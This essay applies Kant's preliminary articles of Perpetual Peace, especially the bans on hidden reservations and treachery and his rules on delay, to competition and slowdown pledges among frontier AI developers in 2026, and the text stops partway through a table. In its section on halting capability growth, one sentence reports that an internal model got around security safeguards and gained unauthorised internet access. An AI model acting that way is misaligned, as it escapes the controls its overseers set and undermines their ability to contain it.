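# Kant's preliminary articles of Perpetual Peace as limits on conduct toward rival AI developers

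## Kant's draft treaty and the competition between AI developers

Immanuel Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) is a philosophical essay in the form of a peace treaty. Kant took the title from a Dutch innkeeper's sign that showed the words beside a picture of a graveyard. The six preliminary articles in the first section prohibit practices that obstruct a lasting peace. The three definitive articles in the second section establish that peace: every state should have a republican constitution, free states should join in a federation to prevent war, and a foreigner who arrives peacefully should not meet with hostility. Two supplements and a two-part appendix follow.

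Kant's use of the treaty form was aimed at the treaties of his time. France and Prussia made peace at Basel in 1795, the year of Kant's draft, and the Kant scholar Pauline Kleingeld (2006) points out in *Kant's Theory of Peace* that their treaty contained secret reservations of just the kind his first article rules out. Before Kant, the Abbé de Saint-Pierre had proposed a federation of Christian rulers with a permanent senate, a court of arbitration and an army to enforce the court's rulings. Kant's federation has no such power over its members, though Kleingeld reads it as a first step toward a stronger union. Its members would therefore still depend largely on one another's word.

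The six preliminary articles, in plain terms, are these:

1. No peace treaty is valid if a party to it secretly holds back grounds for a future war.
2. No state may acquire another independent state by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift.
3. States shall gradually abolish their standing armies.
4. No state may take on debt to finance its struggles with other states.
5. No state may interfere by force in the constitution or government of another state.
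6. No state at war may commit acts that would make mutual trust impossible in a later peace, such as using assassins or poisoners, breaking the terms of a surrender, or inciting treason in the enemy state.

Kant makes the first, fifth and sixth articles binding at once in all circumstances and allows states some delay in carrying out the other three. In this report, a hidden reservation is an undeclared intention, held while making an agreement, to reopen the conflict when it suits. Treachery, the concern of the sixth article, is hostile conduct that exploits the trust an enemy must place in you if the conflict is ever to end. All six articles are prohibitions, so a state can obey them without waiting for anyone else to sign.

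In the second part of the appendix, Kant adds a test for plans that affect other people. He writes that "all actions that affect the rights of other human beings" are unjust if their maxims, the principles on which people act, are "incompatible with publicity". A maxim fails this publicity test if announcing it beforehand would wreck the plan by provoking everyone's resistance. Kant argues that such resistance can only come from the injustice with which the plan threatens everyone. One of his examples is a ruler who makes promises to other states but thinks he may break them whenever his own state's welfare is at stake. If he said so openly, the other states would avoid him or unite against him, so his maxim is unjust.

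Any plan that fails the test is wrong, but passing doesn't prove that a plan is right, because a power strong enough to ignore everyone's resistance doesn't need to keep its plans secret. This limitation matters in any contest where one party might gain a large lead.

Kant was writing about states. Applying his articles to AI developers is this report's own argument, not an established doctrine. It is based on his text, the scholarship on it and the record of what developers have done.

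### The rivals

The parties are frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI models. In the United States they include Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Grok). Chinese developers include DeepSeek. Both countries' governments treat AI as a matter of national power.

By September 2026 many people inside the American companies were calling the race dangerous. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow it on their own, and were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Two months earlier, 1,386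 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

The leading companies could in theory slow their own models at any time, as Huamani and Chan (2026) observe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. They are held back by competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and a White House that does not want to lose its lead over China. "Cannot" therefore means that nobody will accept the loss of slowing down alone. The claim also comes from interested parties. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits during the same period.

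On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for a slower pace of AI development, and within hours the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes four laboratories that rarely agree on anything setting aside years of feuds in a single day. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* pointed out that competing incentives could easily undo this. Rivals who say they want an agreement but have good reason to doubt that the others would keep it are in roughly the position for which Kant wrote his preliminary articles.

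### Companies have judges

The main objection to the comparison is that states at war have no common judge, while companies live under courts, contracts and competition law. Kant stresses this difference. He calls war a regrettable expedient for a condition in which no court can decide the matter "with legal authority". Inside a state, the authorities have power over both sides and so protect each from the other. A person there may treat another with hostility only after suffering an actual injury. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy*, Kant holds that state coercion of this kind protects freedom because it stops acts that would take away someone's freedom.

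American developers live in that second condition. They can sue each other, and their customers can sue them. On September 18, 2026, four paying subscribers sued four of the developers, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. They allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of a subscription. The case, Buist v. Anthropic, rests on the Sherman Act, the main US statute against agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' own public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

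This complicates the comparison in a way that the objection leaves out. Kant's states need a treaty because they have no court over them, but the American companies are subject to a court that may forbid them to make one. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work could begin without one. Companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, and Law360 reported the administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The matter was still in dispute in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law already allows genuine safety cooperation.

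The plaintiffs do concede one thing. They have no objection to a company that decides by itself to slow down, as Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports; they object to companies agreeing to do it. Limits modelled on the preliminary articles fall largely on the permitted side of that line. A developer that refuses to deceive its rivals or sabotage their work needs no waiver, because it needs no agreement. (Announcing the refusal in public, alongside similar announcements by competitors, might carry some legal risk, given what this complaint is made of.)

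Kant wrote these limits for states with no court to judge between them, and it is hard to see how having courts would release companies from them. In Kant's argument, a state may assert its rights by force because no court can help it, but the prohibitions rule out some acts even then. A court reduces what a party may do by force and removes none of the prohibitions, so they hold at least as firmly where there is a court as where there is none.

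Kant also remarks that people living under a government each believe they would faithfully respect the rights of others if they could be sure that everyone else would do the same, and that the government partly provides this assurance. A company under the law therefore has less of an excuse than a state outside it for failing to respect its rivals' rights. Kant does not accept the excuse in either case, since each must act rightly "however others may happen to act".

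The reply shows that the limits are no weaker for companies, but it doesn't show that companies have much need of them. Two firms that despise each other can still do business if a court can enforce their contracts, and fraud and the theft of trade secrets are already illegal, independently of Kant. His articles add most where no law covers the conduct or the law can't be enforced.

In the autumn of 2026, AI developers had a common judge, but that judge had almost no federal law to apply to the pace of AI development except the law against agreements between competitors. The White House accord of September 29 included Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Musk's company and the chipmaker Nvidia, and it covered internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. But the commitments were voluntary, and Washington was only considering whether to give them legal force, according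 to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

### Which of Kant's reasons carry over

Companies differ from states in other ways besides having a judge, and some of Kant's reasons do not apply to them. The second article forbids buying a state because a state is a society of human beings, which nobody else may dispose of. Shareholders own a company and may sell it, so a merger of two laboratories does not treat a people as property, though it may be unwise or anticompetitive.

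On Kleingeld's reading, other states may not force a state to join Kant's federation, because doing so would override the citizens who together make its laws. A company has no such citizens, so its government may impose common rules on it without wronging anyone in that way.

Kant's reason for the third article applies better to AI developers. He says standing armies provoke states to keep outdoing one another in numbers of soldiers, without any limit, until keeping the peace costs more than a short war and the armies themselves become a cause of attack. The AI race is a fairly similar escalation, with computing power in place of soldiers. The idea that the burden of competing would drive a company to strike first is much more speculative.

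Among AI developers, the nearest counterpart to Kant's peace is a condition in which rivals can make agreements about dangerous work and have grounds to believe each other when they do. Ending all competition between them would create a cartel, and the public would be right to object.

### Rivals in different countries

The comparison is closest between laboratories in different countries. No court has effective authority over both OpenAI and DeepSeek, and neither the American nor the Chinese government answers to a judge that could compel it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) happens to make a similar distinction in its three-step plan. Anthropic takes the first step alone, by giving outside evaluators employee-level access. The second step needs coordination among companies in democratic countries, with government support where the law makes that difficult. The third needs coordination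 with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", and the plan stresses the challenge of verifying their compliance.

The US and China show little trust in each other. In the Axios report, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". China called the American companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a pause, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but applauded the White House's steps toward an incident hotline with China. Although the two countries are not at war, their rivalry resembles what Kant calls the state of nature, in which a neighbour is a standing threat simply by living nearby under no common law. Kant's articles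 would apply directly to a state AI project, since the rival would then be a state.

Most of the foreign rivals are companies, though, and the sixth article is hard to apply to parties that are not states. In *Redrafting Perpetual Peace*, the security scholar William Banks examines this problem in modern war. The Geneva Conventions model the lawful fighter on the state soldier, who serves under a responsible command, wears a visible insignia, carries arms openly and follows the laws of war. A soldier who meets these conditions gains immunity for acts that would be crimes in peacetime, and full protection as a prisoner. Insurgents can hardly ever meet them, so they gain neither, and the weaker side often turns to forbidden tactics to make up for its disadvantage. Banks asks what incentives might bring such groups to accept the rules, but he offers no new wording for the article.

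The same question arises for a laboratory that is behind. It has more to gain from forbidden methods than the leader does, and it may have had no part in writing the rules. The four companies that endorsed a slower pace on September 12, for example, were all American. Banks also asks what states owe for the conduct of private contractors they hire, citing the guards who shot unarmed civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square in 2007. A government would face much the same question if it let a private laboratory do to foreign rivals what it would not do openly itself.

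The parallel with insurgents is limited, because Banks's fighters often reject the existing order outright, whereas an AI company has customers, property and future dealings to lose. Kant's reason for the sixth article applies whenever two sides will one day have to take each other's word, whether or not they are states or wear uniforms. Anthropic and DeepSeek are as likely to be in that position as Prussia and France were.

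## Why treachery is forbidden even against an enemy who uses it

Kant defends the sixth article in one dense paragraph. Its argument has six steps, and some are claims of principle while others are predictions about how people at war behave:

1. War is a makeshift for states that have no court to settle their quarrel. (Principle.)
2. Without a court, nobody can declare either side the unjust enemy, and neither side has the standing to punish the other. (Principle.)
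3. Some trust in the enemy's way of thinking must survive in the middle of the war, or the two sides could never conclude a peace. (Mostly empirical.)
4. Without that trust, the fighting degenerates into a war of extermination. (Empirical.)
5. A war of extermination could destroy both sides and all right along with them, so states must never fight one or use means that lead to one. (Principle.)
6. The acts that the article forbids, such as poisoning, do lead to one. Once states take up such practices they go on using them after the war, which destroys the purpose of having peace. (Empirical.)

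It follows that no state may ever use these means. In the fifth step, Kant uses "right" to mean the legal order under which each person's freedom can coexist with everyone else's.

The trust in the third step is narrow. A besieged garrison needs to believe that if the besieger promises its men safe passage in return for the fortress, he will not shoot them as they march out. It doesn't expect him to be kind or to tell the truth about where his guns are.

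The empirical steps are the weak part of Kant's argument. He says that treacherous means lead "inevitably" to extermination, but European governments have bribed, poisoned and spied on one another for centuries, and many of their wars still ended in treaties. The claim that treachery makes peace harder to reach and easier to lose is easier to defend, but it doesn't support an absolute ban like Kant's. If treachery only raises the risk of endless war, a state close to defeat might reasonably take that risk.

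The third step also seems to have exceptions, since one side may win so completely that it needs no agreement. Even then, the winner usually needs the enemy to believe its promises, because troops who expect to be shot after surrendering have a strong reason to keep fighting.

Thomas Hobbes would have doubted that there was any trust to protect. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that kings have no common power above them, so they face each other like gladiators, with weapons pointed and spies in each other's countries, and that a commitment nobody can enforce is empty. Kant agreed that no world government would enforce the peace, and he thought one would probably become a despotism. Because his federation would have no enforcer, it depended on states keeping some trust in one another.

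AI developers have no literal counterpart to a war of extermination, since bankrupting a laboratory is far less serious than a massacre. The nearest equivalent is a race in which no developer will ever again believe another's offer to slow down. The harm from such a race would depend on how dangerous the technology is. If the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are right about the danger, the harm would be severe, and most of the people harmed would not work for any of the companies.

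### What treachery does to the side that uses it

Kant gave another argument two years later, in section 57 of the *Doctrine of Right*, the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). A state under attack may use any means of defence except those that would make its subjects unfit to be citizens. Using such means would also make the state unfit to count as a person with equal rights in relations between states. So the state may not use its subjects as spies, use them or even foreigners as assassins or poisoners, or employ people to spread false reports. Kant is inclined to count snipers who lie in wait for individuals as assassins.

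Kant doesn't explain why such work makes people unfit to be citizens. The most likely explanation is that citizens live together by relying on one another's word and leaving force to the law. A government that trains a man to win strangers' trust and then poison them is teaching him to do what citizenship requires him to give up, and he brings that training home when the war ends. The government has also shown other states that it will betray their trust when that is useful.

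The passage ends by condemning underhanded means because they would destroy the trust that a lasting peace requires, so Kant's two arguments overlap. But the sixth article concerns the harm treachery does to the relation between two states, which may already have broken down. Section 57 adds that treachery harms the people of the state that uses it and that state's standing as a treaty partner, whether or not the enemy is honourable.

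Only part of this applies to companies, whose employees are not subjects and can resign, but the point about standing applies better. Suppose a laboratory has its staff feed false results into a joint testing programme to mislead a competitor. Regulators and future partners will then have to rely on reports from staff who have practice in falsifying results and managers who asked them to do it. This worry is plausible, though nobody has measured how far such habits spread inside a company. Kant's mention of foreigners also rules out hiring an outsider to carry out the deception.

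Kant forbids more than the modern law of war, which allows an army to spread misinformation. Military lawyers classify that as a ruse, a deception that breaks no trust the enemy is entitled to. So the ban on treachery needs an explanation that doesn't condemn every deception.

### Rules for people who should not be fighting

Both of Kant's arguments apply to aggressors as well as defenders, even though an aggressor has no right to fight at all. In *Ius In Bello I*, the philosopher and legal scholar Arthur Ripstein (2021) compares the aggressor to an unlicensed driver and to someone who has kidnapped a child. The driver shouldn't be on the road, but he must still stop at a red light, and he commits a second offence if he doesn't. Similarly, the kidnapper has no right to look after the child but must still feed it.

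Rules of this kind make sense as extra prohibitions that do not permit the activity itself. An aggressor who fights by the rules is still an aggressor, just as an unlicensed driver who stops at every red light still has no licence.

Ripstein's central example of treachery in *Rules for Wrongdoers* (2021) is the false surrender, which lawyers call perfidy. Soldiers raise a white flag, wait for the enemy to come forward, and open fire. Ripstein argues that this turns the possibility of peace into a weapon of war and so leaves no way out of the war. The wrong is the same whichever side commits it. It is also specific to war. Ripstein denies that it is just a violation of a general ban on deceit, which explains why an army may still hide its tanks under netting.

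Ripstein argues in *Kant and the Law of War* that war is a condition in which force decides everything, and that the standards for judging conduct in war come from what makes it wrong to be in that condition. Surrenders and truces are how the people fighting can stop force from deciding. Someone who fakes them uses more force and also damages the means of ending its use.

AI developers are not at war, so a wrong specific to war doesn't automatically apply to them, but they can commit one with the same structure. A developer might offer to halt a dangerous training run if its rivals halt theirs, while intending to continue as they wait. It would gain its lead through the kind of offer that could have let all of them step back. If Ripstein is right, the rule against this binds even a company that should never have entered the race, so its managers can't argue that one more wrong makes no difference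 because the whole enterprise is reckless.

The moral philosopher Jeff McMahan (2021), in *The Battle of the Lexicons*, rejects much of Ripstein's account of war but accepts this part. An aggressor can fight his war without faking a surrender, so the comparison with driving holds for treachery. McMahan thinks it fails for the rules about whom a soldier may attack. Ripstein takes these rules to forbid attacks on civilians and other protected people, and an aggressor can obey them. McMahan thinks soldiers who are only defending their country against aggression aren't legitimate targets either, because they have done nothing to make themselves so. An unlicensed driver can still drive correctly, but an aggressor can't fight without attacking these soldiers, so he breaks the rule with nearly every shot.

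McMahan's distinction shows how far limits of this kind can reach. A reckless AI company can build its model without deceiving its competitors, but it can't avoid endangering the public while it remains reckless. So a developer might treat its rivals with complete honour and still do serious wrong to everyone else, and its conduct toward the rivals would be no defence.

### Wars that end without negotiation

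Christopher Kutz, a commentator on Ripstein's lectures, asks whether Ripstein's focus on perfidy leads him to put too much weight on a negotiated peace. Kutz thinks the breach of trust and the lack of honour also matter in themselves.

The objection is strongest in a war that nobody expects to end by negotiation. Suppose one side is about to collapse, and everyone knows no terms will be offered or accepted. A platoon on the losing side fakes a surrender and kills the men who come to accept it. The act seems just as vile as it would in any other war. Those men held their fire out of mercy and died because of it, and we can explain why that is wrong without mentioning peace talks. Kant himself calls such acts "dishonorable stratagems" before he discusses how wars end.

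Ripstein returns to perfidy in his response to the commentators, where he also answers the charge that reasoning from categories is empty. The lectures already contain the basis for a reply to Kutz. A battlefield surrender is itself a small peace, which two groups of soldiers make on the spot without diplomats. Whoever fakes one, even in the last week of a lost war, acts on the principle that an offer to stop fighting is just another opportunity to fight. The lectures' claim therefore does not depend on each false surrender ruining a treaty that diplomats would otherwise have signed.

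The reply seems sound, but it depends heavily on how one describes the act. McMahan objects to this elsewhere in Ripstein's argument. He thinks it absurd that a conquered people who regain the strength to expel their conqueror should have a right to do so that depends on whether the original war has technically ended. He doesn't raise this objection against the ban on treachery, but a sceptic could ask why it should matter that a trick counts as "using peace as a weapon" if, on this occasion, it would save lives.

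Kutz's concerns help here because they draw attention to the people who held their fire and died. But they also have a gap, because a breach of trust requires someone who trusted, and an enemy who has already cheated probably trusts nobody.

The ban might instead rest on consent. Oona Hathaway, another commentator, stresses that international law is voluntary, and that states agree to short-term constraints because these serve their long-term interests. If agreement were the only basis of the ban, one side's breach might well release the other. But rival AI developers have made no general agreement about treachery, so a ban between them must rest on either the trust it protects or the principle it expresses.

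### A rival who has already broken faith

Suppose two developers publicly agree not to start larger training runs until outside evaluators have tested their current models. One secretly starts a run anyway, and the other finds out. May the second developer pretend to wait while it trains a larger model of its own, or propose a new agreement only to slow the first one down?

The reason treachery is forbidden even against an enemy who uses it depends on why treachery is wrong, and Kant's text supports two readings. On the trust reading, the ban is meant to protect the trust that a later peace will need. On the principle reading, treachery is wrong because of the principle a person acts on in committing it, regardless of how it affects trust.

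The trust reading explains the ban only weakly in this case, because the first developer's cheating has already destroyed most of the trust and deceiving it in return destroys little more. The injured developer still has reasons to hold back. Trust comes in degrees, and enemies who broke one truce have sometimes kept the next. Other developers and governments are also watching how the injured developer behaves. And a company can replace its chief executive much more easily than a country can replace its king, so the people who cheated may not be at the next negotiation.

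But all these reasons depend on circumstances. If nobody is watching, no further negotiation will follow, and the winner will be so far ahead that it never needs to rely on anyone's word again, then the trust reading gives no reason to refrain from treachery. A developer that believes AI will give somebody a decisive lead may think it is in that position, so the ban would fail when the temptation to break it is greatest.

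On the principle reading, the second developer's false offer is wrong for the same reason as the first developer's deception. Both use an agreement to stop as a way of getting ahead, and that remains true even though the first developer's conduct changes what the second can expect from it.

The obvious objection is that the second developer's principle is narrower than that, because the developer would deceive only those who had deceived it first. If everyone followed this rule, honest developers would never deceive one another, and peace among them would seem possible.

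One answer comes from the second step of Kant's argument. Without a judge, nobody can settle who cheated first. Each side tends to believe the other did, and developers could easily disagree in good faith about whether a particular training run broke an agreement. A rule that permits deceiving whoever cheated first would then let both sides deceive. This answer no longer applies when the cheating is proved or admitted.

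A better answer is to imagine the developer announcing its rule. If a company declared that it makes false offers to rivals who have cheated it, no rival under suspicion could accept any offer from it, including the honest ones. The policy works only while it is secret. By contrast, a company can announce that it will resume training if its rivals do, and the announcement may even help to keep them honest. This is close to Kant's publicity test, applied to a general policy and not to a single act. (An army can admit that it uses camouflage and go on using it. It can't admit that it fakes surrenders and expect anyone to accept the next one.)

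Kant discusses nearly the same case in a note to section 42 of the *Doctrine of Right*. A besieger agrees to let a garrison leave its fortress and then attacks the men as they march out. If his opponent later does the same to him, Kant says, the besieger has no grounds for complaint. Yet both do wrong in the highest degree, because they rob the idea of right of all validity and hand everything over to violence. Shell (2005) observes in *Kant on Just War and ‘Unjust Enemies’* that the main text has the same structure. Kant argues there that people who feud where there is no law do each other no injury, since one harm cancels the other, but they injure right itself.

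Kant thus agrees with the common feeling that a cheat who gets cheated has nothing to complain about, but he denies that this makes it permissible to deceive the cheat. His note is the clearest evidence that he held the principle reading, at least by 1797.

A wrong done to "right itself" also harms other people. The next garrison that wants to surrender may find that nobody will accept its offer. When AI developers break faith with each other, the public is in a similar position. It broke no promise, but its safety may depend on whether companies can still make a bargain and be believed.

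### Grotius on keeping faith

Kant dismissed the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius as one of the "sorry comforters" whose books states cite to justify their wars, but the two hold similar views on keeping faith with enemies. In *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), Grotius calls the duty to perform what we promise "one of the most inviolable Laws of Nature" and says we owe it to enemies as much as to anyone. He adds the practical reason that without good faith there would be no hope of peace. He also thinks a sensible person stays on guard against an enemy at all times, so we can keep our word without trusting the enemy to do the same.

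Grotius and Kant disagree about acts that break no promise. Grotius thinks spying is lawful and cites Moses, who sent spies. If a commander declines to use them, Grotius attributes this to magnanimity or to the commander's confidence in his own strength. He even allows a killer to strike an enemy by stealth, as long as the killer owed the victim no loyalty, because his test is whether someone broke a pledge. Kant forbids such methods whether or not anyone has given his word, because he asks whether states that fought this way could ever trust each other again. His hostility to spies is hard to apply to companies that constantly watch each other's products.

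Grotius also says that if one party fails to do its share, the condition of the other party's promise has lapsed, and the other can stop performing without treachery. The injured developer may therefore start its own training run. But it may not pretend to keep the agreement while it trains, since it would then be exploiting the agreement instead of leaving it.

### Limits on the kind of means

In section 60 of the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant defines an unjust enemy as one whose publicly expressed will, in word or deed, reveals a maxim that would make peace among nations impossible if everyone followed it. His example is the violation of public treaties, so a rival who has broken a public agreement could reasonably be called an unjust enemy.

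Against such an enemy, Kant writes, a state's right has no limits of quantity or degree, but it does have limits of quality. The injured state may not use every means, but it may use those that are permissible in themselves to whatever extent it has the power. One older English translation that still circulates reverses this and says that the right has no limits of quality, though its next sentence still says that the state may not use every means. Shell explains the missing limit of degree by the purpose of war in Kant's theory. A state fights to preserve itself and not to punish, so no rule of proportion between offence and penalty applies. The limits that do apply depend on whether mutual trust will be possible later.

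Section 60 seems to conflict with the sixth article, which says that nobody can declare either side an unjust enemy, but the conflict is probably smaller than it looks. The article concerns the original quarrel, such as who has the better claim to a province, which only a court could settle. Section 60 concerns a principle that a state has displayed in public, which others can see for themselves. But they still have no judge, and Kant concedes that without one, every state judges its own cause.

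Scholars disagree about the role of the unjust enemy in Kant's theory. *Kant und der ungerechte Feind* (2011) treats the figure as someone who undermines the effort to build international law, not as part of the law of war. Santiago Oropeza (2023) rejects the view, held by Carl Schmitt and Brian Orend among others, that the passage on the unjust enemy makes Kant a just war theorist, someone who thinks war can be morally right when it has the right cause. Kant forbids answering an unjust enemy with treachery, however these disputes are resolved.

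A developer whose rival has cheated can still respond without treachery. It can end the agreement, publish what happened, sue where there is a court, ask governments to act, withhold cooperation, compete as hard as the law allows, and refuse the rival's next offer. McMahan describes soldiers who surrender only because guarding them would slow their captors down and expose the captors to an ambush. If a spy reveals the plan in time, McMahan thinks the captors may refuse the surrender and go on fighting. But if the soldiers expose themselves to fire while trying to surrender, he thinks it would be wrong to take advantage of that moment to attack them. One may decline an offer that one has good reason to think is a trick, but may not pretend to accept it in order to attack.

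Kant's definition also requires an unjust enemy to have shown his principle in word or deed, which rules out much of what rivals say about each other as evidence. The US Treasury Secretary's remark that "the Chinese won't pause" is a prediction, and a prediction that a rival will cheat doesn't make the rival an unjust enemy. It may be a good reason to demand proof before slowing down.

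## Articles that bind at once and articles that allow delay

A developer that demands proof before slowing down is asking to delay, and Kant allows delay for some duties but not for others. Directly after the sixth article, he sorts the six into two kinds. Articles 1, 5 and 6, against hidden reservations, forcible interference and treachery, are strict, so a state that is violating one of them must stop immediately. Articles 2, 3 and 4, on acquiring states, standing armies and war debt, leave some room for judgement about timing, so a state may postpone carrying them out as long as it does not "lose sight of the end" that justifies the postponement.

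A state with a standing army has the same duty as every other state but is allowed more time to fulfil it.

Kant doesn't explain why some articles bind at once and others allow delay, but the likeliest reason is practical. A state can stop hiring poisoners immediately, because stopping takes only a decision. But when a state already has an army or a province, people have arranged their lives around it, and dismantling it badly can do harm. This explanation fits Article 4 less well, since a state can also simply decide to stop borrowing, though a government that pays its soldiers with loans could hardly do so overnight.

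### Territory already acquired

Kant works out the rules for delay only for the second article, which forbids acquiring states by inheritance. A prince who inherited a neighbouring duchy in 1760, for example, may not inherit another from now on. But he may keep the duchy for the time being, because restoring its freedom too hastily could defeat the purpose of the article. Kant gives no example of this, but one would be a duchy left without a working government next to a greedier prince. The prince may not put off the restoration to the Greek calends, the emperor Augustus's phrase for a date that doesn't exist.

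Kant calls this arrangement a permissive law. The idea looks contradictory because laws require or forbid things, and this one merely permits something, so he addresses it in a long footnote. He answers that the ban and the permission don't contradict each other because they apply to different things. The ban covers how states acquire territory in future, and the permission covers what they already hold.

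The permission also depends on good faith. When the prince inherited his duchy, every state regarded inheritance as a lawful way to acquire one. Kant says this excuse no longer applies under a civil constitution, where the holder must give up such a possession as soon as its unlawfulness is discovered. American AI companies operate under a civil constitution, so they couldn't use Kant's permission to keep a competitor's stolen trade secrets, for instance, until it was convenient to give them up.

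In *Kant y el derecho de guerra*, Santiago Oropeza (2023) applies the permissive law to war itself, explaining how Kant can allow a state to fight an unjust enemy and still not be a just war theorist.

### A test for delay

Kant had only states in mind and never set out a test, but his remarks yield three questions for anyone who says "not yet":

1. Does the party still publicly hold the end that it is postponing?
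2. Would acting now defeat that end?
3. Is there a condition that could really come about and that would finish the delay?

Anyone who must answer "no" to any of these questions is refusing the duty, whatever they call it. In the duchy example, there is also a limit on what the prince may do during the delay. He may delay giving up what he already holds, but he may not take more in the meantime.

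### Halting capability growth alone

Kant's third article, on standing armies, is the closest to the question of whether a frontier developer should stop making its models more capable even if nobody else does. Standing armies drive other states to outdo them, and AI models seem to have a similar effect on rival laboratories. Amodei concedes in his November essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company that says the others will carry on anyway therefore leaves out that its own progress is part of the reason they do.

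How much a halt would help depends on who halts. A clear leader has the weakest excuse for continuing, because if it stops, its rivals have a fixed target and less reason to hurry. If a laggard stops, the others may hardly notice, and if one of four closely matched companies drops out, the other three still have each other to beat.

Kant adds that a hoard of money would alarm neighbouring states as much as an army does, if they could measure it. They are provoked by the strength they can see. Some of the pressure among AI developers must likewise come from published test scores and launch events, and a company could cut back on those without giving up any research.

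The example of the duchy strengthens the case against delay. A company can halt growth without deleting its existing models, just as a state can stop enlarging its army without disbanding it, and Kant's permissive law allows no delay in stopping enlargement. On a strict reading, a developer that calls for a slower pace while training a bigger model every few months resembles a prince who promises to free his duchy and then inherits another.

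That reading may be too strict for armies. Kant separates future from present only when he discusses territory, and a state that stops recruiting while its neighbour recruits may not survive long enough to disarm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains the fullest version of this argument for AI. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In the terms of the test, pausing too soon would defeat the purpose of pausing.

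This is a prediction, and the evidence for it is thin because no leading company has tried a long halt by itself, only short ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. In November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted this. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% that morning. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and six weeks is much shorter than a year.

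The strength of the excuse therefore depends on the length of the halt and the company's position. The excuse is strong when the halt is indefinite and the company is level with careless rivals, but weak when the delay is a few weeks to fix a known problem, which both companies have now shown they can manage.

Kant exempts one kind of military preparation from the third article, the voluntary and periodic training of citizens to defend their country. The obvious counterpart in AI is defensive work, such as the plan in OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* to give advanced models to people who protect computer networks. But OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that these capabilities can also help attackers. A part-time militia can't easily invade another country, whereas a model that finds security holes in order to close them can also find them for someone who wants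 to exploit them. An exemption for defensive AI would therefore soon cover almost everything.

### Borrowing to build

Kant's fourth article concerns the use of credit as a weapon. He has no objection to a state that borrows to build roads or to store grain against bad harvests. But creditors don't all demand their money at once, so the debt can grow without limit, and a ruler can use it to start wars that he couldn't have paid for out of taxes. When the state goes bankrupt, it harms other states that had no part in the borrowing. Kant thinks this injury entitles them to ally against it.

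AI developers also spend money they hope to earn later, which lets them build faster than their present income allows. A collapse could hurt suppliers, lenders and pension funds that never chose to join the race. But the comparison fails in two ways. First, much of the money isn't debt. Ortutay reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November by selling shares, and shareholders can't demand repayment. Second, Kant's distinction between borrowing for roads and borrowing for wars is hard to apply, because the same data centre serves paying customers one day and trains the next model another.

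The analogy still supports caution about commitments. A developer that has promised its lenders revenue that only a stronger model could bring in has made it harder for itself to hold back. If it then argues that it can't afford to slow down, it is citing a problem it created.

### Pledges tied to rivals' conduct

Since early 2025, the leading American developers have taken their rivals' conduct into account in their safety policies. Anthropic had made the firmest promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original 2023 policy as a public pledge not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, confirms that the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

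Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists commitments that depend on competitors and concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams. The last row below shows the case the appendix leaves open.

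| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to them, can argue strongly that they contain the risk | "Meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay until it can |
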